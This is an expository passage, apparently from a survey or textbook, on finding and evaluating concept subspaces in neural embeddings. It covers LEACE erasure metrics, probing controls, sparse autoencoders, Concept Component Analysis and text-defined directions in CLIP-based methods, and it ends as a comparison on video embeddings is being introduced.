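Naowarat and colleagues split each embedding into the parts inside and outside a proposed subspace, then train new linear probes on each part for the concept and for a second concept. This gives four measures, each with a best and a worst value set by a probe on the whole embedding and by always guessing the most common value.

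| Measure | Definition | Best value | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | accuracy for the concept, inside | accuracy on the whole embedding | accuracy of the constant guess |
| Leakage | accuracy for the concept, outside | accuracy of the constant guess | accuracy on the whole embedding |
| Purity | error for the second concept, inside | error of the constant guess | error on the whole embedding |
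| Interference | error for the second concept, outside | error on the whole embedding | error of the constant guess |

High retention with low leakage means good containment, and high purity with low interference means good disentanglement. If the whole embedding barely encodes the concept, leakage will be low for any subspace, so the measures mean little. Work on concept bottleneck models, which predict a label from concept scores, uses "leakage" differently, to mean unintended information in those scores, as in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* by Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026).

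### Gender and profession in BERT

The first experiment used BERT, an encoder-only model, on short biographies labelled by gender (2 classes) and profession (28 classes). Linear probes on the full embedding predicted gender with 99.1% accuracy and profession with 74.7%. Always guessing the same label would have scored 53.5% for gender and 30.0% for profession. All figures below are percentages.

| Subspace | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
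|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| | LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| | Covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| | Random | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| | *Best value* | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| | LDA | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| | Covariance | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
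| | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| | Random | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| | *Best value* | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

Logistic regression and LEACE both succeed when judged by retention alone. But a new probe still predicts gender with 98.7% accuracy after the gender direction found by logistic regression is removed, compared with 58.6% after LEACE.

LEACE matches LDA on retention and purity, and almost exactly matches the covariance method on leakage and interference. Both matches follow from the algebra. Because LEACE subtracts its readings along the writing directions, a probe inside its subspace can use only those readings, which are the ones LDA uses. A probe outside the subspace can use only weight vectors perpendicular to the writing directions, as is also true after the covariance method. LDA and LEACE therefore read gender equally well, and their leakage differs only because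 they subtract different directions.

Disentanglement can depend on which concept the researcher erases. Erasing gender with LEACE raises the error for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, while erasing profession raises the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Naowarat and colleagues attribute this partly to gender having a single direction, which is unlikely to overlap much with the directions that encode 28 professions. They also point out that the best disentanglement values are unreachable if the concepts themselves are entangled, as they are when some professions are mostly male.

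The random subspaces are a useful check on retention. When BERT had been fine-tuned to predict professions, a random subspace retained 84.1% accuracy for profession, as much as the whole embedding, so any method would have looked successful on retention. LEACE, whose guarantee does not extend to new data, did worse on the fine-tuned model, with a gender leakage of 68.5%.

### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

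The second experiment used the eleventh layer of HuBERT, a speech encoder used without a decoder, which outputs a vector for each short slice of audio. The concepts were 39 phones (speech sounds) and the speaker's identity. Naowarat and colleagues fitted the subspaces on five hours of speech from 40 people, then trained and tested the probes on speech from 40 other people.

LEACE's phone subspace retained 82.6% accuracy out of a possible 87.8%. Leakage, the accuracy of a probe outside the subspace, was 29.6%, compared with 7.8% for a constant guess. Logistic regression retained slightly more accuracy, 87.0%, but its leakage was 85.6%. Naowarat and colleagues count LEACE's result as strong containment, which is fair compared with the other methods, although its leakage was still nearly four times the accuracy of guessing. LEACE's phone subspace held little information about speakers (purity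 94.3%, best value 97.3%), and removing it barely affected speaker information (interference 21.2%, best value 20.1%).

The speaker subspace failed on containment. Retention was 48.9% out of a possible 79.9%, and leakage was 54.4%, so speakers were easier to recognize from outside the subspace than from inside. The subspace was still well disentangled from phones. Earlier layers of HuBERT had higher speaker retention but also higher leakage, and no layer had a well-contained speaker subspace.

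When Naowarat and colleagues fitted the subspace on the same 40 people whose voices trained the probe, leakage fell to 2.7%, the level of a constant guess. So the directions that tell one group of 40 voices apart differ from those that best separate another group. Naowarat and colleagues then fitted LEACE on 1,172 speakers and allowed the subspace to take up more of the embedding's 768 dimensions.

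| Speakers used for fitting | Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,172 | 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 1,172 | 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 1,172 | 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 1,172 | 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 1,172 | 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| *Best value* | | 80.0 | 2.7 | 92.1 | 12.2 |

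At a fixed 40 dimensions, using about 29 times as many speakers raised retention by 12 points and cut leakage by about 15. Containment came close to its best values only at several hundred dimensions, and by then the subspace was no longer specific to speakers. At 700 dimensions, a probe inside it misclassified 13.9% of phones, compared with 12.2% on the whole embedding, because a subspace that takes up 91% of the space will contain most concepts. Removing 500 dimensions raised the phone error only to 17.1%.

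Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with any concept whose values cannot all be sampled, such as the identity of a face. For tense or smiling, the fitting data include every possible value.

### Why the subspace need not be unique

Suppose two coordinates of an embedding both record smiling. Each is +1 for a smile and −1 otherwise, plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.4. Either coordinate alone predicts smiling correctly 99.4% of the time, so smiling is still predictable after one of them is removed. The two perpendicular directions therefore both have near-perfect retention, and both leak. The only single direction whose removal erases the smile is (1, 1), because that leaves only the difference between the coordinates, where the smile cancels out.

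BERT's gender directions show a similar pattern. The directions from logistic regression and the covariance method both retain at least 99.1%, but their leakage differs by 40 points, so they cannot be the same. Researchers have often drawn conclusions about a concept's geometry from a subspace chosen for its retention. Naowarat and colleagues warn that these conclusions may not hold for another subspace with equally high retention, and suggest checking leakage first.

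Even when a subspace is correct, the rest of the embedding can also reveal the concept if the concept is correlated with something else. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, imagine a language model that encodes a verb's number (singular or plural) on one axis and its dictionary form on the other. If "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, the second axis fully reveals the number, and the only way to prevent this is to erase the verb as well. They therefore combine the concept part of one embedding with the remainder of another, so that the two vary independently, and measure how much each part determines the number of the word the model predicts. By this measure, a single LEACE direction held a large share of the information about verb number in English. The test requires a model that outputs words, so it can't be used on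 an encoder alone.

Angles in an encoder-decoder are as ambiguous as in the language models that Park and colleagues studied, because a decoder can undo any invertible matrix A applied to the embeddings. Suppose the writing directions for smiling and for glasses are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and A sends (a, b) to (a + b, b). Smiling still moves embeddings along (1, 0), but glasses now move them along (1, 1), so the angle between the two directions falls from 90 to 45 degrees. The reading direction for smiling changes from (1, 0) to (1, −1), which gives the same value as before. Two concepts may therefore be perpendicular in the raw coordinates only because of the coordinates that training happened to produce.

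The choice of coordinates also affects leakage after orthogonal removal, because changing coordinates can change which directions are at right angles. LEACE gives equivalent results in any coordinates, because its reading and writing directions change together. If we whiten the embeddings first, these two directions coincide for a yes-or-no concept, so removing LDA's direction orthogonally becomes the same operation as LEACE. LDA's gender leakage of 99.0% is therefore partly a result of removing its direction orthogonally in BERT's original coordinates.

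The special inner product of Park and colleagues is a reply to this ambiguity. If g and h are concept directions among the vectors γ for possible next words, they replace the ordinary product g·h with

⟨g, h⟩ = gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ h,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. Multiplying every word vector by A leaves this product unchanged, because the covariance changes in a way that compensates. The justification rests on an assumption about vocabulary: learning that a randomly drawn word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In LLaMA-2, most pairs among 27 concepts were close to perpendicular under this product. The exceptions mostly made sense. For instance, capitalization was related to some of the language pairs, and German capitalizes all its nouns.

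Park and colleagues' argument does not determine a unique inner product. An inner product in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, and making d concepts mutually perpendicular fixes only d(d − 1)/2 of them. They say they have no principle for choosing the remaining d and set them all to 1. The idea is also hard to apply to a model like SONAR, where no word vectors multiply z directly. One could instead use the covariance of the embeddings, as LEACE does when it whitens. But that covariance comes from natural text, in which French sentences might be about men more often, so the assumption is harder to defend.

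### Controls for what the probe has learned

A probe may succeed because the encoder represented the concept or because the probe learned it from other information in the embedding. If a linear probe fails, the concept may be absent, or the embedding may encode it nonlinearly.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for the first problem. They trained probes to predict 45 parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a text encoder that gives each word a vector depending on its context. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech, which it keeps in every sentence. The encoder cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can do well only by memorizing each word's label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

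A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have learned almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy at 97.2%. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may be more accurate only because the probe can identify the word more easily from it.

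Each random label has to be assigned to something that recurs in the test data, such as a word. If a researcher shuffles labels example by example instead, held-out accuracy falls to chance even for a very powerful probe. For photographs, one could give each person a random label and test on other pictures of the same people. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to language models. One of its controls gives every state at a given position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, because position was the suspected shortcut.

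Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in the control, so the control tests pure memorization, unlike real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that scored about 94% on parts of speech also scored 74% on the control. This made it look like the least selective method, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The control score was probably high because an embedding encodes which word it came from, so it already contains the information needed for the control task. Low selectivity means that the probe could have learned the labels itself, but does not prove that it did.

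Another baseline is the same encoder before training. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports linear probes for a large set of two-way distinctions in a language model. On the untrained network, median accuracy was already 65% on the vectors passed between layers and 80% on the hidden units, where chance was 50%. After training, the median was above 99%. So 80% accuracy on the trained hidden units would not have been evidence that training produced the concept. Random projections are a similar check on how a concept subspace is used. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), they predicted the final label nearly as well as learned concept projections did.

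### Non-linear probes

A failed linear probe is only weak evidence that the concept is absent, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes. A small neural network trained on the same embeddings may still find it. For example, *TaCo* (2023) reports that LEACE prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender in the embeddings of several text encoders, but small neural networks could still recover it.

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) tried to hide gender from such networks in BERT embeddings of the same kind of biographies. They first applied an orthogonal version of LEACE, then learned a second projection that made the whole distribution of embeddings, not just the mean, as similar as possible for the two genders. With 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions left, a non-linear probe's accuracy for gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% achieved by always guessing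 the more common gender. But accuracy for profession also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. LEACE removes a single dimension for gender, so the one-dimensional subspace that passed the linear test held only the part of gender that linear probes can read.

Profession information is lost partly because the erasure is restricted to projections. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained a non-linear encoder on top of the frozen embeddings, and a decoder that rebuilds each embedding from the erased version and the gender label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the erased version does not have to contain it. With gender accuracy at about 56%, profession accuracy was about 74%.

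The controls matter more with non-linear probes, because a flexible enough probe can compute any property the input determines if the embedding preserves all the information in the input. The combinations below distinguish the three cases. "Baseline" means the constant guess.

| Case | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Non-linear probe on control labels or an untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
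| Concept absent | near baseline | near baseline | near baseline |
| Present but not linear | near baseline | high | much lower |
| Learned by the probe | low or high | high | about as high |

Results may not match any one row exactly. A non-linear probe may also fail because it was trained on too few examples, so the concept's absence is the hardest of the three cases to establish.

### Days of the week in a circle

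Some concepts fit in a linear subspace but not along a line. Lee and colleagues gave the example of the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. Suppose day k, counting from Monday as 0, has the embedding (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). A linear probe with one weight vector per day, equal to that day's embedding, scores 1 for the right day and at most 0.62 for any other, so it is always correct. The plane passes the containment test because no information about the day lies outside it. The accuracies don't show that the days form a circle, so a researcher has to plot the seven class means to see it.

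A single direction separates the days much less well. Along the first axis, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62. Other directions separate those two but put other days close together. Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart on the circle, but even the best single direction leaves some pair only 0.19 apart, so moderate noise would make them hard to tell apart.

Whether a linear probe succeeds also depends on the question. Weekend days are easy to identify because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, so a straight line can separate them from the rest. If the question is whether a day is the first, third, fifth or seventh of the week, a straight line classifies at most five of the seven days correctly, because those days alternate with the others around the circle. The embedding still determines the answer completely, so a non-linear probe could get all seven right.

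The circle also has no single writing direction for "one day later". The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point 154 degrees apart, so adding the same vector to every day cannot move each one forward by a day. That requires rotating the plane.

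## Finding concept directions without labelled examples

The estimators described so far all need labelled examples, such as faces with and without a smile. A researcher without labels can break the embeddings into recurring components and then work out what each one represents. Another option is to describe a concept in words and use a model trained on images and text to turn the description into a direction.

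### Principal components

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which embeddings vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C. The calculation does not favour concepts that people would name. In the smiling-faces example, where C = [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], the first component points along (1, 0.55), which is 29 degrees from the writing direction and 68 degrees from the best reading direction. It detects smiles with 75% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for the difference of means and 95.2% for LDA.

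Principal components must also be perpendicular, and each is a single line. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) looked for subspaces instead, using image encoders followed by a classifier. They wrote the vector at each image position as a combination of a few other such vectors, grouped the vectors that depended on one another, and took the leading principal components of each group. In basketball photographs, the groups matched shirts, heads, the ball and the gym's floor or walls. Principal components of all the vectors gave less coherent regions, and none matched the ball. They compared the methods by eye, on a few classes.

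### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns many more directions than the embedding has dimensions and rebuilds each embedding from only a few of those directions. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis that a network can encode more features than it has dimensions if few are active at once (summarized in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, 2025).

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings from E5, an encoder-only sentence model used for search. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers, and the autoencoder has 12,288 features, each with its own vector wⱼ. The autoencoder processes an embedding z as follows.

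1. Subtract a learned offset b and compute a score for every feature, sⱼ = wⱼ·(z − b).
2. Set negative scores to zero, keep the 32 largest and set the rest to zero. The results are the activations hⱼ.
3. Rebuild the embedding as b plus the sum of hⱼwⱼ over the active features.

Training keeps E5 frozen and adjusts the vectors and the offset to reduce the squared distance between z and its rebuilt version across 3.8 million sentences from Wikipedia. An extra term in the loss trains the features that never activate, so that they predict the error left by the others.

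The rebuilding step is linear, but the encoding is not, because whether a feature stays active depends on the other features' scores. Suppose there are three features in two dimensions, (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), with no offset and only one allowed to be active. The embedding (1, 0.2) activates the first feature at 1, and (−0.4, 0.9) activates the second at 0.96. Their sum, (0.6, 1.1), scores 0.6 on the first and 0.52 on the second, so only the first stays active. A linear encoder would have added the two earlier results, leaving both features active. A researcher who wants a true linear projection can use the raw score sⱼ, which is a different quantity from the activation.

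Shin and Kim also use the same vector for scoring and rebuilding, whereas many sparse autoencoders use separate ones. A feature's reading and writing directions must therefore be the same. In the smile example, those directions are 39 degrees apart, so no single feature of this kind could match both.

With 32 active features, the rebuilt embeddings account for 92.6% of the variance, meaning that the squared error is 7.4% of the embeddings' total squared distance from their mean. The total number of features made little difference, since 4,096 already reached 91.4%. Shin and Kim also report that the absolute cosine between two features' vectors averages 0.041, and they take this low overlap as evidence that the features are distinct. But random directions in 1,024 dimensions would average about 0.025, so we would expect low overlap even from features that represent nothing.

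The features are numbered but unnamed, so Shin and Kim gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the sentences that activated a feature most strongly and asked it to identify a specific common theme or report that there was none. Some of the labels are very narrow, such as "Critical Reception of Media" and "Reference to Number 21". Another feature responds to "Ajax", whether the word refers to a Dutch football club, a British warship or a hero of the Trojan War. The top sentences for a feature labelled "Rosetta & Rose Entities" include one about translation software and one about a school called Rosemont. Both features seem to track a string of letters more than a meaning.

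A label derived from the top sentences also doesn't show what weaker activations mean, or whether the feature activates every time the concept appears. Shin and Kim named only features with low overlap. They say most of these received a coherent label, but don't give the share. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a stricter check, which is to write new inputs from the label and see whether they activate the feature. *Xetrieval* (2026) changes the training data, adding embeddings of machine-written descriptions of each document to encourage more interpretable features.

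### Switching off a feature in a search

Shin and Kim used the features to change search results without retraining E5. They encoded the query, set one activation to zero, rebuilt the embedding and searched for the sentences closest to it.

For the query "The updated safety guidelines applied only to heavy machinery operators," the ordinary search returned sentences about workplace safety. Switching off feature 4,940, which the language model had labelled as industrial safety, moved the top result down to ninth place. Sentences about rules moved up, including one about rest breaks for drivers and one about permits for film crews.

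A second query was about a record for the longest jump, broken at the Olympic trials. With the "jumping activities" feature off, the results shifted towards records in other sports. However, a sentence calling Mike Powell the world record holder in long jump stayed in fourth place, so some of the concept remained in the query. Other active features, such as those for athletics or particular athletes, may carry some of the same information. Setting hⱼ to zero removes only hⱼwⱼ, and unlike LEACE, it guarantees nothing about what a new probe could still detect.

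The comparison also lacks a control. The ordinary search uses the original embedding, while the altered search uses one rebuilt from at most 32 features. Rebuilding the query without removing a feature would have separated the effect of the removal from the effect of the approximation. There are also too few examples to show how often the method works.

### Comparison with supervised probes

If labels are available, a supervised probe is usually the better choice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used 113 text classification data sets to compare probes trained on a language model's ordinary internal vectors with probes trained on a sparse autoencoder's activations. It tested conditions in which sparse features seemed likely to help, such as scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled training data. In every condition, logistic regression on the ordinary vectors did better on average.

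*Position* (2025) argues that this happens because a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vectors imperfectly, so its activations hold less information about any given concept than the vectors do. The argument is inconclusive, because a non-linear encoder can lose information and still make what remains easier for a linear probe to use. For instance, giving each day of the week its own feature would make odd and even days linearly separable. Results on the 113 data sets suggest that such gains do not outweigh the losses on average. *Position* concludes that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, which a supervised probe cannot do.

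Results for image encoders are better, though on a looser test. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trained probes to recognize 100 kinds of object from the features of sparse autoencoders fitted to DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP. Most of the probes were more than 85% accurate, and all those for BLIP were more than 90% accurate. So the features together retain most of the information needed to recognize the objects. But each probe can combine thousands of features, so its accuracy doesn't show that any single feature represents a particular kind of object.

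*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trained logistic probes, each on a single feature, using sparse autoencoders of different sizes for the language model GPT-2. Accuracy did not consistently rise with size, and the pattern differed among the eight data sets, so a larger autoencoder does not guarantee a feature that better matches a chosen concept. Finding the best match also requires labels, even though the features are learned without them. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), for example, tests features as concept detectors by scoring the best-performing feature for each labelled concept.

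### Why good reconstruction is weak evidence

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it rebuilds the embeddings. All 1,024 principal components together would rebuild E5's embeddings perfectly, as would the 1,024 original coordinates, though neither set necessarily corresponds to concepts. Requiring sparsity rules out these trivial solutions, but it doesn't guarantee that the directions the autoencoder finds correspond to concepts.

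Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data made from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, whose true features are unknown, they compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values.

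| Measure | Trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Either the trained features are barely more meaningful than random ones, or the scores cannot distinguish the two. Korznikov and colleagues conclude the latter, and this limitation applies to any study that relies on these scores alone. A random baseline for Shin and Kim's features would be informative and easy to add.

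A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct embeddings well and still miss a concept that accounts for very little variance. In the earlier example of 1,024 noisy coordinates with class means 2 apart, the concept adds about 0.1% to the total variance if the classes are equally common, yet a probe along the right direction is 84% accurate. A sparse autoencoder that leaves 7.4% of the variance unexplained could miss this concept completely.

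Training for sparsity can also produce features that don't match the concepts people use. Suppose "animal" adds a vector a to an image embedding and "tiger" adds a further vector t, so a photograph of a tiger has the embedding a + t. The features a and t together rebuild this embedding exactly, but so does a single feature pointing along a + t. Training for sparsity favours the single feature, and the "animal" feature then activates for other animals but not for tigers. Researchers call this absorption. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* lists absorption and feature splitting, in which a concept breaks up into narrower ones as the sparse autoencoder grows, as signs that optimizing sparsity and reconstruction may not yield natural features.

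The same thing happens even when every feature has a name from the start. SpLiCE rebuilds a CLIP image embedding z from the text embeddings of a few words. For each image, it chooses non-negative weights wⱼ that minimize ‖z − Σwⱼtⱼ‖² + λΣwⱼ, where tⱼ is the text embedding of word j. Zhou and Gerych (2026) tested it in *ConceptBasis* on photographs of objects with 174 concepts. On average across concepts, the concept's own word had zero weight in 92.7% of the images that had the concept. For 41 concepts, it had zero weight in all of them. For one photograph of a tiger, the active words included "tiger", "snowy" and "wildlife", but the weight of "animal" was zero. The labels came from a language model and may contain errors, but errors could hardly explain a failure this large.

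The design of a sparse autoencoder also limits which concepts it can find. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), keeping only the k largest feature scores suits concepts that differ in angle and all need about the same number of dimensions. Setting only negative scores to zero suits concepts that a linear boundary can separate. Either design can miss concepts arranged differently. Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee more interpretable features. In *Tree SAE* (2026), the design that reconstructed the activations most closely had less interpretable features than its rivals.

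More direct tests exist. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* measures whether search still works on the rebuilt embeddings, which at least shows that they keep the information needed for that task. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses collages of known objects to check whether each kind of object has a feature that activates when it is present.

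### Concept Component Analysis

Part of the difficulty is that sparse autoencoders come with no definition of what a correct feature would be. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, propose one for language models. They assume that hidden concepts with discrete values, such as tense or topic, generate both a text x and the token that follows it. Using the same model of next-token prediction as Park and colleagues, with f(x) as the text's vector and γ(y) as the token's, they prove that, approximately,

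f(x) = Aℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists the logarithm of the probability, given the text, of every value of every concept, and A and b are fixed. The proof needs three conditions.

- The vocabulary is diverse enough that the differences between token vectors span the whole space.
- The text almost completely determines the concepts.
- Any two tokens imply similar probabilities for the concepts.

The first condition makes it possible to recover f(x) from the log-odds between tokens, since each log-odds is f(x)·(γ(y) − γ(y₀)). Liu and colleagues argue that it almost always holds. The second is plausible for the language of a paragraph but less so for the mood of a three-word sentence. The third is the hardest to accept. "Roi" makes it almost certain that a text is French and "king" that it is English, so these two tokens imply almost opposite probabilities for the language. Liu and colleagues defend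 the condition by pointing out that a token usually gives information about only a few concepts, but one strongly affected concept is enough to violate it.

If the result holds, it explains why linear probes work. The difference between two entries of ℓ(x), such as the log-probabilities of past and present tense, is the log-odds that a logistic probe is trained to estimate. A linear map can recover this difference if A keeps it distinct from the rest.

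The unsupervised method learns a linear map that is meant to undo A, followed by a linear decoder that rebuilds f(x). Many maps would rebuild it equally well, so Liu and colleagues also require that few concepts be active. A sparse autoencoder would apply this requirement to the features themselves, but they apply it to approximate probabilities because a log-probability of zero means certainty. Their encoder doesn't zero negative scores, but it does include a normalization step. In the best version, this step rescales each vector by its own spread, so the encoder is not strictly linear.

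The best version of the features had correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 with supervised estimates for 27 concepts from Park and colleagues' word pairs, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. These tests used Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. On the 113 data sets, probes trained on a few examples often did better with the new features, but the differences were not statistically significant. The new features also did better on nearly all of eight further data sets where the test data differed from the training data. So the method improves somewhat on sparse autoencoders for these language models. The theorem does not extend to E5, CLIP or SONAR, which do not predict the next token from a single dot product with the embedding.

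### Directions from text

CLIP gives matching images and captions similar vectors, so the text embedding of "a photo of a red object" can serve as a concept direction. Its dot product with an image embedding is a reading for "red". Because we name the concept first, we don't have to work out afterwards what the direction represents, but the direction reflects only how CLIP matches images with text.

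For a concept with many values, such as colour, the text embeddings of those values span a subspace. In *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations*, Fioresi, Caba Heilbron and colleagues (2026) used these text embeddings as the rows of a matrix A and projected each image embedding v, a row vector, onto the subspace as vAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A. The inverse corrects for overlap between the text embeddings, whose shared part would otherwise be counted several times. The researchers then grouped images by attribute and measured how accurate the groups were.

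| Images | Original CLIP embeddings | Projected onto text subspace | Map trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | 48.8% | 60.3% | 73.0% |
| People performing actions | 65.2% | 64.9% | 80.0% |
| Film shots | 20.8% | 32.2% | 51.6% |

The names alone added more than 11 points on two of the three collections. Training with labels produced larger gains, which suggests that much of the relevant information lies outside the text subspace, or that the projection gives its directions the wrong weights.

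Most image encoders have no matching text encoder. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) use a single linear layer to map such an encoder's embeddings into CLIP's embedding space. They run unlabelled ImageNet photographs through both the frozen encoder, which gives an embedding z, and CLIP. They then find the matrix W and offset b that minimize the average squared distance between Wᵀz + b and CLIP's embedding of the same photograph. To score a concept, they compare Wᵀz + b with the concept's CLIP text embedding t.

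The score is equivalent to a reading in the original encoder along the direction Wt, because (Wᵀz + b)·t = z·(Wt) + b·t. (The method uses cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of the aligned embedding.) Because W is fitted by least squares, Wt is exactly the direction a linear regression would give if trained to predict CLIP's score for the text from z. CLIP's scores therefore replace human labels, and errors in them can carry over to the direction. W also depends on the photographs used for fitting, so correlations in those photographs affect the direction just as they would with human labels.

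Encoders trained only on ImageNet did surprisingly well. Self-supervised ones, which were trained without labels, sorted photographs into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. Most of the encoders recognized colours better than the CLIP model they were aligned to, but most were only slightly better than chance at reading digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the encoders had never learned to distinguish digits, which would not help much with ImageNet, though CLIP also did poorly on handwritten ones. They also tested 28 labelled attributes on a ResNet-50. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random image with the attribute scores higher than one without it, averaged 0.8.

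The same alignment can also be used to name directions. Moayeri and colleagues took the weight vector for each class in three image classifiers, mapped it into CLIP's space and had a language model produce one word for it. People judged the word relevant to pictures of the class in 92% to 95% of cases. This method could help name the features of a sparse autoencoder, but class weight vectors are an easy test because each is already known to correspond to a class.

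### EZPC and the choice of basis

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses text-defined directions to break CLIP's classifications down by concept. CLIP classifies an image by finding the class name whose text embedding t has the largest dot product with the image embedding v. The paper's method, EZPC, multiplies both embeddings by a matrix A with one column per concept, and classifies by the dot product of the results, (vA)·(tA). Each concept contributes one term to this dot product, so a user can see how much "a red head" added to the score for "cardinal".

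Training starts with A set to the text embeddings of the concepts and minimizes two losses. The matching loss is the mean squared difference between A and those embeddings. The reconstruction loss, weighted by λ, compares the class probabilities computed from the new scores with CLIP's original ones.

The reconstruction loss cannot identify the concepts by itself, and only the matching loss ties the columns of A to their names. Each class score equals vAAᵀtᵀ, so replacing A with AR, where R is any rotation of the concept space, leaves every score unchanged because RRᵀ = I. But each column of AR is a mixture of the old columns, so the names no longer apply.

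Ozdemir and colleagues trained EZPC on 80 of 100 ImageNet classes, tested it on all 100, and reported the harmonic mean of its accuracy on the 80 training classes and on the other 20. CLIP scored 69.3%. EZPC's score rose with λ, from 35.8% at λ = 0.01 to 68.2% at λ = 1 and 69.2% at λ = 100. But at λ = 100, unrelated concepts appeared among the top contributions, so they used λ = 1 for most experiments. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the gap was larger, with EZPC scoring 48.1% and CLIP 53.0%.

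Even at the chosen settings, some explanations included wrong concepts. The explanation for "cardinal" included "a pack of dholes" (wild dogs), and the explanation for a picture of the sea included a hammock that was not in it. The hammock appears because each concept's contribution is its reading for the image multiplied by its reading for the class name, so an association with the word "sea" can raise the contribution. The decomposition accounts exactly for EZPC's score, but not every contribution reliably shows what is in the picture.

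### GRACE and the cost of readable weights

Text and image embeddings occupy different regions even in paired encoders, which makes it hard to rebuild one from the other. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with GRACE, a method that rotates the text embeddings. GRACE first computes the cosine between an image or video embedding and each concept's text embedding. A small neural network multiplies each cosine by a factor between 0 and 1, and a softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. GRACE then rebuilds the embedding as wCQ, where w is the row of weights, C has one text embedding per row and Q is a learned orthogonal matrix.

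Only the last step is linear. Training uses category labels, though no concept labels. One loss term encourages similar weights for examples in the same category, such as cooking videos, and different weights for examples in different categories. The reconstruction loss doesn't require an exact copy of z, only that the rebuilt embedding be closest to its own original and that similarities between examples stay the same.

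Peirone and colleagues compared Q with three alternatives on video embeddings from the Perception Encoder. Faithfulness is how well the rebuilt embeddings preserve the original model's predictions in a video search. The last column is the rank correlation, times 100, between how similar two videos' concept weights are and how similar people judge the videos to be.

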